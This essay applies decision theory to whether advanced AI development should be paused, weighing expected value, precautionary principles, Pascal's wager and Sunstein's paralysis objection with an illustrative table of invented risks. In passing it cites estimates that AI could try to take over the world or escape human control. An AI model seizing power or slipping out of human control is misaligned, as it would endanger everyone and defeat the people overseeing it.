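# Choosing between options that all carry a risk of catastrophe, including a pause

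## A choice in which no option is safe

Some decisions offer no safe option. Continuing a dangerous activity might end in catastrophe, but stopping it has dangers of its own. A government that gives up its nuclear weapons can no longer fire them by mistake, but it may tempt a rival to attack. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers several rules for ranking the options, and different rules can rank different options first.

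The debate over pausing the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is about a choice in which every option carries a risk of catastrophe. A pause is a halt to building more capable AI systems. Users could keep today's chatbots exactly as they are, as 80,000 Hours points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. The things people call a pause otherwise vary widely in scope and length. OpenAI, one of the leading developers, stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). That halt covered one company and lasted a few weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes a similar announcement from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which put off training its next model by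 at least six weeks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a far larger pause in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop every country from advancing towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely, which might take decades.

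Supporters and critics of a pause both accept that it would carry risks. Scher and colleagues list several for their own agreement, including the loss of beneficial AI and some new routes to authoritarian power, though they think the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarianism too. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants developers to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. Losing those benefits would be a harm, perhaps a huge one, but a world under permanent dictatorship might count as a catastrophe. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that a pause isn't feasible, on the ground that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons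 since the treaty meant to stop their spread. If that is right, the danger is that people will rely on a pause that does not hold.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) says there is no "risk-free baseline" to compare with developing superintelligence. He likens humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must choose between having risky surgery and leaving the disease untreated.

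It is hard to say how much risk is acceptable without looking at the alternatives. Scher and colleagues hold that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Rodriguez and Cox, in a 2026 podcast and video, describe another international proposal, Plan A, under which each country would regulate its own AI companies and all the others could verify what it was doing. One of the people behind Plan A puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt it, but supports it because every alternative looks worse. The two percentages may not measure the same thing, since "total catastrophe" could include more than extinction. A fixed limit such as 10% only helps if at least one option falls below it. If none does, the chooser has to compare the options' risks, which requires more exact terms.

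### The parts of a decision

An *option* is anything the chooser could do, including nothing, which the Alignment Forum's *Decision theory* page calls the null action. The other options depend on who is choosing. The United States could perhaps bring about a worldwide halt together with China, but not alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. That objection has much less force against a joint halt than against the United States stopping alone.

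A *state of the world* is a fact or set of facts that affects the result and that the chooser neither knows nor controls. One example is whether current training methods would keep a far more capable AI system under human control. An *outcome* is the result of taking a particular option in a particular state. For example, continuing development may lead to a very good future if the methods work and to extinction if they fail.

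A *catastrophe* is an outcome worse than some stated threshold. People set the threshold in different places, so a figure for "the chance of catastrophe" means little unless the threshold is given. Scher and colleagues think that humanity could probably survive AI-assisted wars, engineered pathogens and police states, however terrible, but that AI systems able to disempower people permanently would plausibly cause extinction. A threshold of extinction therefore excludes disasters that might kill a large part of the world's population, some of which would count if the threshold were the lasting collapse of civilisation. *Tail risk* is the danger from outcomes that are both extreme and improbable. The name comes from graphs of probability, which thin out into tails at either end.

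The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five common meanings of *risk*. In decision theory, a choice is "under risk" when the probabilities of its outcomes are known, as in roulette. It is under *uncertainty*, often called Knightian after the economist Frank Knight, when the chooser can list the outcomes but does not know their probabilities. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that only textbook cases with fair dice and coins clearly belong to the first category, and that people who say they are deciding under risk have chosen to simplify the problem by treating its probabilities as known. The probabilities of an AI catastrophe are not known in the way that those of dice are. Scher and colleagues report that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has put the chance of a catastrophic result at 20%, and that Amodei has put it at 10–25%. Nobody can check these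 figures against past cases, because there are none. They are considered judgements, and another informed person could reach quite different ones.

When probabilities are available, or when someone is willing to supply them, the *expected value* of an option is the sum of the values of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For outcomes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ and values v₁ to vₙ:

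EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

The formula needs values on a scale where the distances between them are meaningful, and there is a standard way to construct one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates it with a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Amsterdam gets the value 0 and Cardiff the value 1. Bangkok's value depends on how likely Cardiff must be in a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam for the traveller to find the lottery ticket as good as a certain trip to Bangkok. If the answer is a 3/4 chance, Bangkok gets the value 3/4, because ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = ¾.

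### Two tests for a decision rule

A decision rule is a procedure for ranking options based on a description of them. One example is "Take the option with the highest expected value", but there are many others, and some don't need probabilities. Two tests help identify the usable ones.

The first question is whether the rule ranks the options. "Never break a promise" is a sound maxim, but it gives no ranking to someone who has made two conflicting promises. In the standard theory, a full ranking must be complete, so that for any two options one is at least as good as the other. It must also be transitive, so that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The usual argument for transitivity is that people whose preferences lack it can lose money for nothing. Suppose someone prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. Starting with A, they will swap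 it for B, swap B for C, and then pay a small sum to get A back. They then have what they started with, but less money.

Completeness is more doubtful as a demand of reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether anyone should be required to compare a world in which two more people learn to read with one in which two more people reach the age of sixty. Having no view seems reasonable. But a government deciding about AI is in a more awkward position, because it will end up with one of the options whether or not it has ranked them.

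The second test is whether the ranking stays the same when the problem is described differently but the facts and values are unchanged. Suppose the numbers used for values record only order, so that 5 is better than 4 but not by any particular amount. An even chance of outcomes marked 2 and 4 has an average of 3, which is higher than the 2.5 for an even chance of outcomes marked 0 and 5. But the best outcome could just as well be marked 10, which would raise the second gamble's average to 5 and reverse the ranking. Averaging therefore makes sense only on a scale like the traveller's, where the sizes of the differences between values are meaningful. On such a scale, one can still add a constant to every value or multiply them all by the same positive number, much as one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, without changing the ranking by expected value.

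Another harmless change is to split one of the listed states into two. Suppose a rule takes the equally weighted average of an option's values across all the states on the list. Carrying an umbrella is worth 6 if it rains and 4 if it stays dry, while leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 9 if it stays dry. The rule favours carrying the umbrella, by 5 to 4.5. If "dry" is split into "dry and cloudy" and "dry and sunny", with the same values in both, the average for carrying the umbrella falls to about 4.7 and the average for leaving it rises to 6. The rule now favours leaving the umbrella at home, even though the new distinction is irrelevant to the decision.

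The third change, which matters most for a pause, concerns which option is called "doing nothing". A government can claim to be doing nothing whether it lets AI companies continue (it is not interfering) or stops them (it is withholding permission). A rule that treats "the activity" as suspect and its absence as safe can therefore rank the options differently depending on which one is labeled the activity.

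### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective measures against serious harm before science has established the harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* presents it as one proposal for how to decide when information is missing and the stakes are high. Its two most familiar wordings come from environmental policy. In Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), states agreed that "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" for putting off "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation" when there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others went further at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, which appears in the Science and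 Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautions when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

The Rio wording only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for not taking precautions. Turner and Hartzell (2004) observe in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that someone who takes no precautions still complies with it as long as they don't use that excuse. The Wingspread wording does require action, but Turner and Hartzell find it vague about what counts as a threat, how much precaution is enough and who should pay for it. "Even abstinence has a cost," they write. The Wingspread group had partly seen this, since they asked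 for a study of all the alternatives, "including no action". A much blunter version of the precautionary principle is what the philosopher Neil Manson calls the catastrophe principle, under which any possibility of a catastrophic effect, however unlikely, justifies a remedy.

### An illustrative table

Table A simplifies the choice about AI and uses invented numbers. An imaginary chooser can bring about any of three options. Under Continue, companies keep developing more capable AI at the pace that competition sets. Under Slow, they must show that their safeguards are good enough before each further step, which is close to what OpenAI proposed for the industry in November 2026. Under Pause, every country halts the development of more capable systems until there is good evidence that it can resume safely, under an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose. Catastrophe here means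 human extinction or the lasting collapse of civilisation.

**Table A. Probabilities of four outcomes under three options (illustrative numbers)**

| Outcome | Value | Continue | Slow | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 8% | 5% | 3% |
| Lasting collapse of civilisation | 20 | 4% | 6% | 12% |
| Ordinary future | 70 | 28% | 39% | 55% |
| Very good future | 100 | 60% | 50% | 30% |

Each column adds to 100%. The table leaves out the states of the world because the percentages already account for them. For example, the 8% under Continue covers every way continuing might lead to extinction. Pause keeps a 30% chance of a very good future partly because a pause can end. From left to right, extinction becomes less likely and lasting collapse more likely. This is an assumption, and someone who thinks that a long halt would be peaceful, or that it would fail and leave the world with badly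 built AI, would use different figures. Using single percentages also treats a choice under uncertainty as a choice under risk, which is the simplification Hansson describes.

The values in the column are moral judgements, which research on AI cannot establish. The traveller's lottery shows what the invented numbers imply. Valuing an ordinary future at 70 means finding it exactly as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of a very good future and a 30% chance of extinction. Many people would prefer the ordinary future to that gamble, so they should value it above 70. Valuing lasting collapse at 20 likewise means finding it exactly as good as a gamble with a 20% chance of a very good future and an 80% chance of extinction.

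The value of the ordinary future depends on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. In his simplest model, these people have on average 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 if it arrives and goes well. If value is measured only by their remaining years of life, and the very good future is the one in which superintelligence goes well, the ordinary future in Table A has to drop from 70 to about 3. Someone who also counts the later generations who would live in an ordinary future, but not if humanity went extinct, could reasonably put it far higher.

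## The argument that any chance of catastrophe is reason enough to act

Some opponents of advanced AI think the decision needs much less detail than Table A supplies, because the possibility that AI might kill everyone is reason enough not to build it. Senator Bernie Sanders told the United States Senate on 2 December 2026 that AI might turn out well without new laws, but that he would be "rather safe than sorry". He wants a pause on advanced systems and a ban on superintelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. The campaign group Stop AI argues in a leaflet that no experiment could show that a system smarter than all of humanity will stay safe forever, so nobody should ever build one. Fortune (2025) quotes Bengio as saying that events such as extinction, or even the destruction of democracies, are so bad that a 1% chance of them is "not acceptable".

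The argument rests on how extinction differs from other harms. After most disasters, the survivors rebuild and learn something about preventing the next one. Extinction leaves no survivors and prevents all later generations from living. Waiting for the benefits of AI seems a small loss by comparison, because people who wait can usually still have them later. People also can't rely on trial and error if the first serious error might cause extinction.

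### Any chance, or a chance this large

Bengio may be using 1% to stand for any small chance, in which case 0.001% would be unacceptable too, and the size of the probability would make no difference. Or he may mean that 1% is already too high, which leaves open whether 0.001% would be. In that case, the argument depends on how large the probability is.

Several recent warnings about AI are based on the size of the risk. Soares, in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, says that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone dies. He adds that a weaker view, that a rush to superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of extinction, has become mainstream among AI researchers. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI systems with human values at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction from AI within a decade at more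 than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Someone who wants to stop AI because of estimates like these should change their mind if the true figure turns out to be one in a trillion, but someone who objects to any chance at all should not.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, a thousandth of the world's population of just over eight billion. This result depends on the size of the reduction. A reduction a thousand times smaller would save only about eight thousand lives in expectation. A project that cut the risk from AI by 0.1 percentage points but raised the risk of extinction from something else by 0.2 points would, in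 expectation, lose more lives than it saved. An argument based on the size of the reduction can therefore account for the risks an action adds by subtracting them.

People often make both arguments at once. Sanders also cited an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, of a 10–20% chance that AI will lead to human extinction within a few decades. Stop AI's leaflet cites a different estimate by Hinton, a 50% chance that AI will try to take over the world in the next five to twenty years. If any chance of catastrophe were reason enough to act, neither would need a figure. Sanders and Stop AI may cite the figures only to persuade readers who would act only on a larger risk, but the figures also give them a second argument if the argument from possibility fails.

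It is also unclear what people must do about an unacceptable chance of catastrophe. Bengio told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that even a 1% chance of something going very badly wrong was not acceptable to him, and concluded that researchers should explore every promising way of solving the technical problems. Stop AI has a similar worry but asks for a permanent ban.

### Manson's three parts

Manson's *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002) gives a way to separate these differences. As Turner and Hartzell summarise it, every version of the precautionary principle has three parts. The *damage condition* states what kind of possible harm counts. The *knowledge condition* states how much people must know about the causal link between the activity and the harm. The *remedy* is what decision-makers must do when both conditions hold, and it can be anything from ending the activity to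 funding research into alternatives.

Versions differ in how they fill in the three parts:

| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wingspread statement | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, even if science has not fully established cause and effect | Unspecified precautions |
| Bengio, speaking to Wiblin | Something going very badly wrong | A 1% chance | Research on many technical approaches |
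| Stop AI | AI that does not stay safe | No experimental evidence that it will stay safe forever | A permanent ban |
| Catastrophe principle | Catastrophe | Bare possibility | Whatever remedy someone proposes |

The catastrophe principle combines the gravest kind of damage with the weakest possible knowledge condition. It requires only that a catastrophe be *epistemically* possible, meaning that nobody knows enough to rule it out. The catastrophe doesn't have to be likely, and nobody needs to have any evidence for it. Stop AI's knowledge condition is almost the same, because without proof that a system will stay safe forever, it remains possible that it won't.

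### The parallel with Pascal's wager

The catastrophe principle closely resembles Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that people should try to believe in God even if they doubt that God exists. Believing is a small inconvenience, such as having to get up early on Sundays, as *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall, 2017) puts it. Not believing might mean missing eternal bliss or suffering eternal punishment. The table compares the two arguments. The threat is real in Pascal's wager if God exists and punishes unbelievers, and in the catastrophe principle if the activity would lead to catastrophe.

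| Argument | Choice | If the threat is real | If it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal's wager | Believe | Infinite gain | Finite cost |
| Pascal's wager | Do not believe | Infinite loss | No cost |
| Catastrophe principle | Apply the remedy | Finite cost | Finite cost |
| Catastrophe principle | Carry on with the activity | Infinite loss | No cost |

*Final paper for PHIL321*, a student essay on Manson's paper, treats believing in God as a dominant choice, at least as good as the alternative whatever the facts are. That is a mistake, because the unbeliever does better if there is no God, and people who carry on with a possibly catastrophic activity do better if it turns out to be harmless. So the argument has to use probabilities and then show that their size doesn't affect the choice.

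It does this with infinity. Let *p* be the probability that the activity leads to catastrophe, *L* the size of the loss if it does, and *c* the cost of the remedy, including any benefits that people give up. Suppose for now that the remedy removes the danger completely. Carrying on then has an expected loss of *p* × *L*, and the remedy has a certain loss of *c*. The remedy is the better choice when

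*p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / *L*.

When the loss *L* is finite, the remedy is justified only above a minimum probability. If the remedy gives up 1 unit of value to prevent a loss of 100, it is worth applying when the probability of the loss is over 1%. If the loss is a million, the probability only has to be over one in a million. The minimum shrinks towards zero as *L* grows. If *L* is infinite, any nonzero probability justifies the remedy, however large a finite amount it gives up, because infinity multiplied by any positive number is still infinity. The catastrophe principle therefore follows from expected value with one extra premise, that a catastrophe is infinitely bad.

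### Adding the missing catastrophe

The remedy's row in the table is finite only because we assume that the remedy removes the danger and creates no comparable danger of its own. The best-known objection to Pascal, the many-gods objection, targets the corresponding assumption about belief. For all anyone knows, as Turner and Hartzell put it, God rewards people who match their beliefs to the evidence and severely punishes those who believe in order to avoid future harm. If so, following Pascal's advice leads to damnation. Such a God may seem less likely than Pascal's, but Pascal's argument was supposed to work however unlikely God was, so its defenders can't dismiss a rival God for being unlikely.

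The political theorist Jon Elster applies the objection to climate policy in *Pascal and decision theory* (2003). Suppose a plausible model of the atmosphere shows global warming ending in human extinction unless people drastically reduce their use of fossil fuels. It seems to follow that they should, since no finite benefit of burning fuel could outweigh extinction. But suppose a plausible model of society shows the reduction causing global economic collapse, then nuclear war, and then a nuclear winter that kills everyone. In a similar example from Manson, as Rendall reports it, emissions cuts lead to a worldwide depression, then militarist governments, then nuclear war.

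The catastrophe principle is now impossible to follow. Burning fossil fuels and cutting their use might each cause extinction, so the principle forbids both. It also forbids a compromise, such as cutting more slowly, because that might cause extinction in its own way. Under the principle, only the possibility of catastrophe matters, so every option is ruled out.

Expected value with infinite losses does no better. Let *q* be the probability that cutting fossil fuels leads to extinction, and *p* the probability that burning them does. The two expected losses are

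*p* × ∞ = ∞ and *q* × ∞ = ∞.

They are equal even if *p* is one half and *q* is one in a trillion. Most people would much prefer the option with the one-in-a-trillion chance, but that preference has to come from some other rule, because the multiplication gives the same result for both probabilities.

The same problem arises if a remedy leaves some of the original risk in place, even if it creates no new one. A treaty that reduced the chance of extinction from 50% to 1% would leave the expected loss infinite, as before. On this calculation the treaty would achieve nothing, even though it would be one of the greatest achievements in history.

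Infinite gains cause a further problem. The philosopher Alan Hájek, whom Rendall quotes, imagines someone who ignores Pascal's wager and goes for a hamburger instead. This person might still end up believing in God, and any chance of that multiplied by an infinite reward is infinite, so eating a hamburger has as high an expected value as going to church. Rendall gives a climate version, in which a government burns as much fossil fuel as it can. That might provoke voters into electing a Green government, or benevolent aliens into saving the planet. Both stories are improbable and the second is absurd, but they are possible. If saving the planet is infinitely valuable, then reckless burning has an infinite expected gain as well as an infinite expected loss, and subtracting one from the other gives no definite answer.

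Similar reasoning can be used against a pause, without any appeal to aliens. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. The post reverses the title of Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to "if no one builds it, everyone dies". wolajacy expects a pause to scare off investors and end in an AI winter, a long slump in funding and progress from which it would be hard to restart. One may well doubt this, since investors might return quickly. Missing out on superintelligence also would not normally count as a catastrophe of the kind used in Table A. But anyone who thinks the bare possibility of catastrophe is reason enough to stop AI must also accept that the bare possibility of a pause causing a catastrophe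 is reason enough not to stop. For example, the principle forbids a pause if a world without superintelligence might later succumb to a plague that superintelligence could have cured.

### The catastrophe principle and Table A

The principle forbids any option that carries a chance of catastrophe, whatever the size of that chance. It therefore forbids all three options in Table A, whose numbers are invented for illustration. The combined chance of extinction or lasting collapse is 12% under Continue, 11% under Slow and 15% under Pause. If only extinction counts as a catastrophe, the chances are 8%, 5% and 3%, and the principle still forbids all three.

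The principle would still forbid every option if the numbers were very different. If the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion under Pause and still 12% under Continue, almost everyone who cares about avoiding catastrophe would choose Pause, but the principle would forbid both. Replacing the table's values for the two catastrophes with an infinite loss doesn't help, because all three options then have an infinite expected loss.

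The principle favors one option only if someone has already decided whether "the activity" is continuing or pausing. By itself, it doesn't rank the options, and it can lead to opposite conclusions when the same choice is described differently.

### Requiring a safe remedy

An obvious repair is to require a remedy only if it carries no risk of catastrophe itself. Manson's objection suggests this repair, since he concludes that a catastrophic effect can't compel anyone to apply a remedy unless they know that the remedy does not also lead to catastrophe. *Final paper for PHIL321* rejects the repair because its condition can never be met. The argument's premise that no imaginable catastrophe can be ruled out applies to remedies too, so it is always possible that a remedy will lead to extinction.

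The repaired principle no longer contradicts itself, but it applies to almost nothing. Even modest remedies fail its test. Research into AI safety might give someone the idea that makes a dangerous system possible, and a requirement to test systems before release might delay a cure for the next pandemic. Neither outcome has to be likely for the remedy to fail. In Table A, where the numbers are again illustrative, Slow and Pause both carry some chance of catastrophe, so the repaired principle requires neither, whereas the original forbade all three options. If nobody has another reason to act, the companies continue, which is not what the principle's supporters intended.

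Defenders of the catastrophe principle might say that the activity needs proof of safety, while the remedy needs only reasonable assurance. This would give them the answer they want, but they would need to justify using two standards. If no experiment could show that a superhuman AI system will stay safe forever, the same is true of showing that a worldwide ban will stay peaceful forever. They could reply that people have far more experience of treaties than of superhuman machines. That may be a good reason to trust treaties more, but it relies on evidence, which the principle was meant to do without.

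### Treating extinction as a finite loss

Rendall suggests a different way out. He argues that human extinction would be a far greater loss than any disaster in recorded history but still a finite one, so probabilities matter again. He takes the idea from a dispute between two economists about extreme climate change. Martin Weitzman had warned of a small but significant chance of ten or even twenty degrees of warming, with damage so great that it could dominate a cost-benefit analysis. William Nordhaus objected that anyone who accepted this reasoning would "drown in a sea of anxiety" about infinitely many infinitely bad outcomes. Rendall thinks Weitzman never meant that the loss was literally infinite, only that it was large enough for a low probability to matter a great deal.

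Fire insurance shows what this kind of reasoning looks like. In Rendall's example, a homeowner hears from one adviser that the chance of the house burning down this year is 1 in 10,000, and from another that it is 1 in 1,000. The homeowner thinks there is a 60% chance that the first adviser is right. Weighting the two figures accordingly gives

0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.00046,

or a little under 1 in 2,000. If a payout after a fire would be worth $500,000 to the homeowner, the insurance is worth about $230 a year, and at $200 it is worth buying. The homeowner buys it even though the house will almost certainly not burn down, and even though the more reassuring adviser is more likely to be right. Relying on that adviser alone would have put the value of the insurance at only $50.

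This preserves much of what is attractive in "better safe than sorry". A small chance of a huge loss can justify an expensive precaution, even if the theory predicting that loss is probably false. But this reasoning does not support the claim that any chance is enough. If the chance of a fire is below 1 in 2,500, the homeowner should keep the $200. The minimum probability would be far lower for extinction, and lower still for someone who counts future generations, but there would be a minimum. The example also leaves out that a pause could itself cause a catastrophe, whereas buying insurance does not make a fire more likely.

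An early version of the precautionary principle, proposed by the philosopher Hans Jonas, has a similar gap. Jonas thought that decision-makers should give greater heed to "the prophecy of doom" than to "the prophecy of bliss", but Turner and Hartzell complain that he does not explain how much greater. Even a precise answer would only help with a choice between doom and bliss, and in the debate over a pause, each side warns that the other's proposal could lead to catastrophe.

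### Sunstein's paralysis objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a broader objection, which doesn't depend on infinite losses or outlandish possibilities. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he takes the strong precautionary principle to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. To avoid attacking an easy target, he adds that the risk must have at least minimal scientific plausibility. He argues that regulation also creates plausible risks, so the principle forbids regulation, inaction "and everything in between".

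He describes several ways this happens. Regulation can deprive people of benefits, as when lengthy testing keeps a useful drug from patients who then die without it. It can replace one danger with another. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and substitutes for asbestos carry their own risks. Regulation can also make people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Estimates of how much regulatory cost leads to one extra death vary widely. The low end is $7 million, one of the more careful studies puts it at $15 million, and another estimate is $50 million.

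Sunstein illustrates this with arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, the existing limit of 50 parts per billion might lead to over 100 deaths a year. A stricter limit of 10 parts per billion would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. If every $7 million spent causes one death, that spending could cause nearly 30. The stricter limit is a good policy if it saves 100 lives and causes 30 deaths, but a bad one if it saves six and causes 13, the toll at $15 million per death. Officials need to know which estimates are closer to the truth, but the strong principle forbids both limits in either case because it treats any plausible risk as decisive.

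Sunstein (2002), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the principle seems to give many people guidance because they look at only some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing out on gains. They tend to think that nature is benign and new technology is dangerous. They worry much more about hazards that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, than about those that don't, such as heat waves. They can also become so absorbed in a terrible outcome that they forget to ask how likely it is. Sunstein suggests that during the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, some people took precautions that involved extra driving and probably put them in more danger.

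These habits can lead people to favour a pause or to oppose one. Someone who sees AI as an intrusion into a previously safe world will notice the risks of continuing and overlook the harm a halt would do. But rapid AI development is now part of the status quo, and people who have grown used to it may overlook its dangers and focus on the disruption a halt would bring. This explains why a rule that forbids everything can seem to each side to forbid only what the other side wants, but it doesn't show which side is wrong.

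### What weaker versions can do

Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein and Manson attack only extreme versions of the principle. Sunstein largely agrees. He calls the weak versions, such as the Rio wording, "unobjectionable and important" and sets them aside. Manson's target is even narrower, since the catastrophe principle is only one way of filling in his three parts. A less extreme version could exclude minor harms from the damage condition, require some evidence in the knowledge condition, or choose a remedy milder than a ban. A rule that made AI companies test a system for signs of a specific, well-documented danger would not paralyse anyone, because most activities would never trigger it.

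The reply succeeds as a defence of precaution in general, but it does less to settle whether to pause. A government can comply with the Rio wording and still pick any of the three options in Table A. A version that requires evidence of catastrophe gives a clear answer when the evidence meets that standard for only one option. Elster's example is a problem for this version because he supposes a plausible model on each side, which is more than a bare possibility. If there is also credible evidence that both continuing and pausing could end in catastrophe, a moderate version has the same problem as the extreme one. Raising the standard further creates another problem, as Turner and Hartzell point out, because a principle that requires too much evidence stops applying to the uncertain cases it was meant for.

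The difficulty may also go beyond badly worded principles. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves impossibility results for two plausible ways of turning the principle into a decision rule. He takes them to illustrate how hard it is to reconcile the principle with accepting any trade-off between the risk of catastrophe and more ordinary goods. One could refuse all such trade-offs, but that would mean giving up any ordinary benefit, however large, to avoid the slightest increase in the risk of catastrophe. Stefánsson says that what to conclude from the results depends on one's other commitments.

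Sunstein's suggestion for global warming is more practical. Supporters of precaution could argue that the risks of warming are far greater than those of reducing emissions. He thinks this would be a sensible way to recast the principle, with officials paying careful attention to unlikely catastrophes and weighing the risks against each other. Rendall, who makes a similar comparison, accepts that nearly anything people do could in principle prove catastrophic, but says there is usually no more reason to fear acting than abstaining. He considers climate change an exception because scientists understand how greenhouse gases warm the planet and have good grounds for thinking that higher concentrations are more dangerous than lower ones. Emissions cuts might conceivably lead to nuclear war, but the case for expecting that is much weaker.

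When every option could lead to catastrophe, that possibility alone can't be a reason to prefer one option to another, though it is a reason to look into each option's dangers. Both supporters and opponents of pausing AI therefore need to point to some difference between the possible catastrophes. For example, there might be better evidence for one, or one might be more probable or worse.

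## How credible a catastrophe must be before it counts

Since bare possibility rules out every option, a natural repair is to count a catastrophe only if it meets some standard of evidence, and to hold the activity and the remedy to the same standard. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who defends a precautionary rule based on maximin (choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad), limits it to "realistic" outcomes. Read's *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* requires a real possibility of very great harm, not merely a logical one. Even Jonas, who wanted people to heed prophecies of doom, meant "well-grounded possibilities of disaster" and excluded "mere fearful fantasies", as Rendall quotes him.

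"Realistic" is too vague to use without a test. One test is whether there is a known mechanism by which the activity would produce the harm, with some evidence for each step. Another is whether the probability of the harm reaches a set cut-off. A catastrophe can pass the first test but fail the second. For example, scientists understand very well how a huge asteroid could wipe out humanity, but the chance of one arriving this year is tiny.

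Gardiner's rule is for cases in which people lack reliable probabilities, but deciding whether a threat is credible enough for the rule to apply involves asking how probable it is. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) argues that any threshold of plausibility therefore requires numerical probabilities. A 0.01% risk of an accident at a nuclear power plant might be acceptable when a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen leaking from a laboratory is not, and the paper argues that only numbers can show where each threshold belongs. It concludes that policymakers might as well use those numbers for a full cost-benefit analysis. This probably goes too far, because setting a threshold takes much less information than a full analysis. Someone may be confident that a risk is above 0.1% and still have no idea whether it is 2% or 20%.

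### False symmetries and true ones

A standard of evidence is most useful when only one side's catastrophe meets it. For example, the danger of warming has a well-understood mechanism, whereas Manson's story about emissions cuts requires a depression, then militarist governments, then a nuclear war. If each step had, for illustration, a 1-in-20 chance given the previous one, the whole story would have a 1-in-8,000 chance, although no single step is absurd. Other routes from emissions cuts to war would add to the total risk, but they would need evidence too.

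Sometimes neither side's story meets the standard. Rendall adapts an example of Elster's in which television broadcasts attract visitors from outer space, who might destroy the Earth or save it from some other threat. The two chances are unlikely to be exactly equal, which raises the question of whether to stop broadcasting *The Simpsons* if a vague hunch makes destruction seem slightly more likely. Rendall takes this question more seriously than most people would, since the idea may seem silly only because everyone is used to television. A standard of evidence excludes both the hostile and the helpful visitors from consideration, so the broadcasters can decide on ordinary grounds.

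In other cases, both catastrophes are credible. Research on new pathogens might provide the tools to stop the next pandemic or might cause it, and missile defences might make a nuclear war less deadly or set off an escalation. Phillips-Robins gives both examples, and adds that AI might cure humanity's worst diseases or destroy humanity. No reasonable standard would rule out the danger on only one side of these choices. The same is true of a pause if there is good evidence that continuing could lead to a loss of human control and that pausing could lead to, for example, a lasting dictatorship. In Table A, whose numbers are invented, the smallest chance of extinction or collapse under any option is 3%, so a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, or even 1 in 100, would not change the table.

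### Too weak or too strict

Turner and Hartzell object that there may be no good place to set the standard. Under the weakest standard they consider, the slightest indication of possible harm is enough, so every risky activity becomes a threat. Even using a little weedkiller in a kitchen garden might count. They add that intuitions about harm are often wrong. For many years, people thought forest fires always damaged the environment, but ecologists now think otherwise.

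On a stronger view, there must be some preliminary evidence that the activity would cause the harm, and some reason to think the harm would be serious. This leaves open how much evidence is enough. Too high a standard would exclude the uncertain cases that precaution was meant for. Extinction from AI is an extreme example, because tests on weaker systems can provide some evidence about it, but only the catastrophe itself would be conclusive.

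Under the weak standard, it is also harder to choose a precaution. Turner and Hartzell distinguish between giving up the activity, making the harm less likely, limiting the damage and repairing it afterwards. The less people know about how an activity causes harm, the less they can tell which of these would work. Someone who has no idea how AI might lead to catastrophe can't say whether a pause would prevent it or only postpone it.

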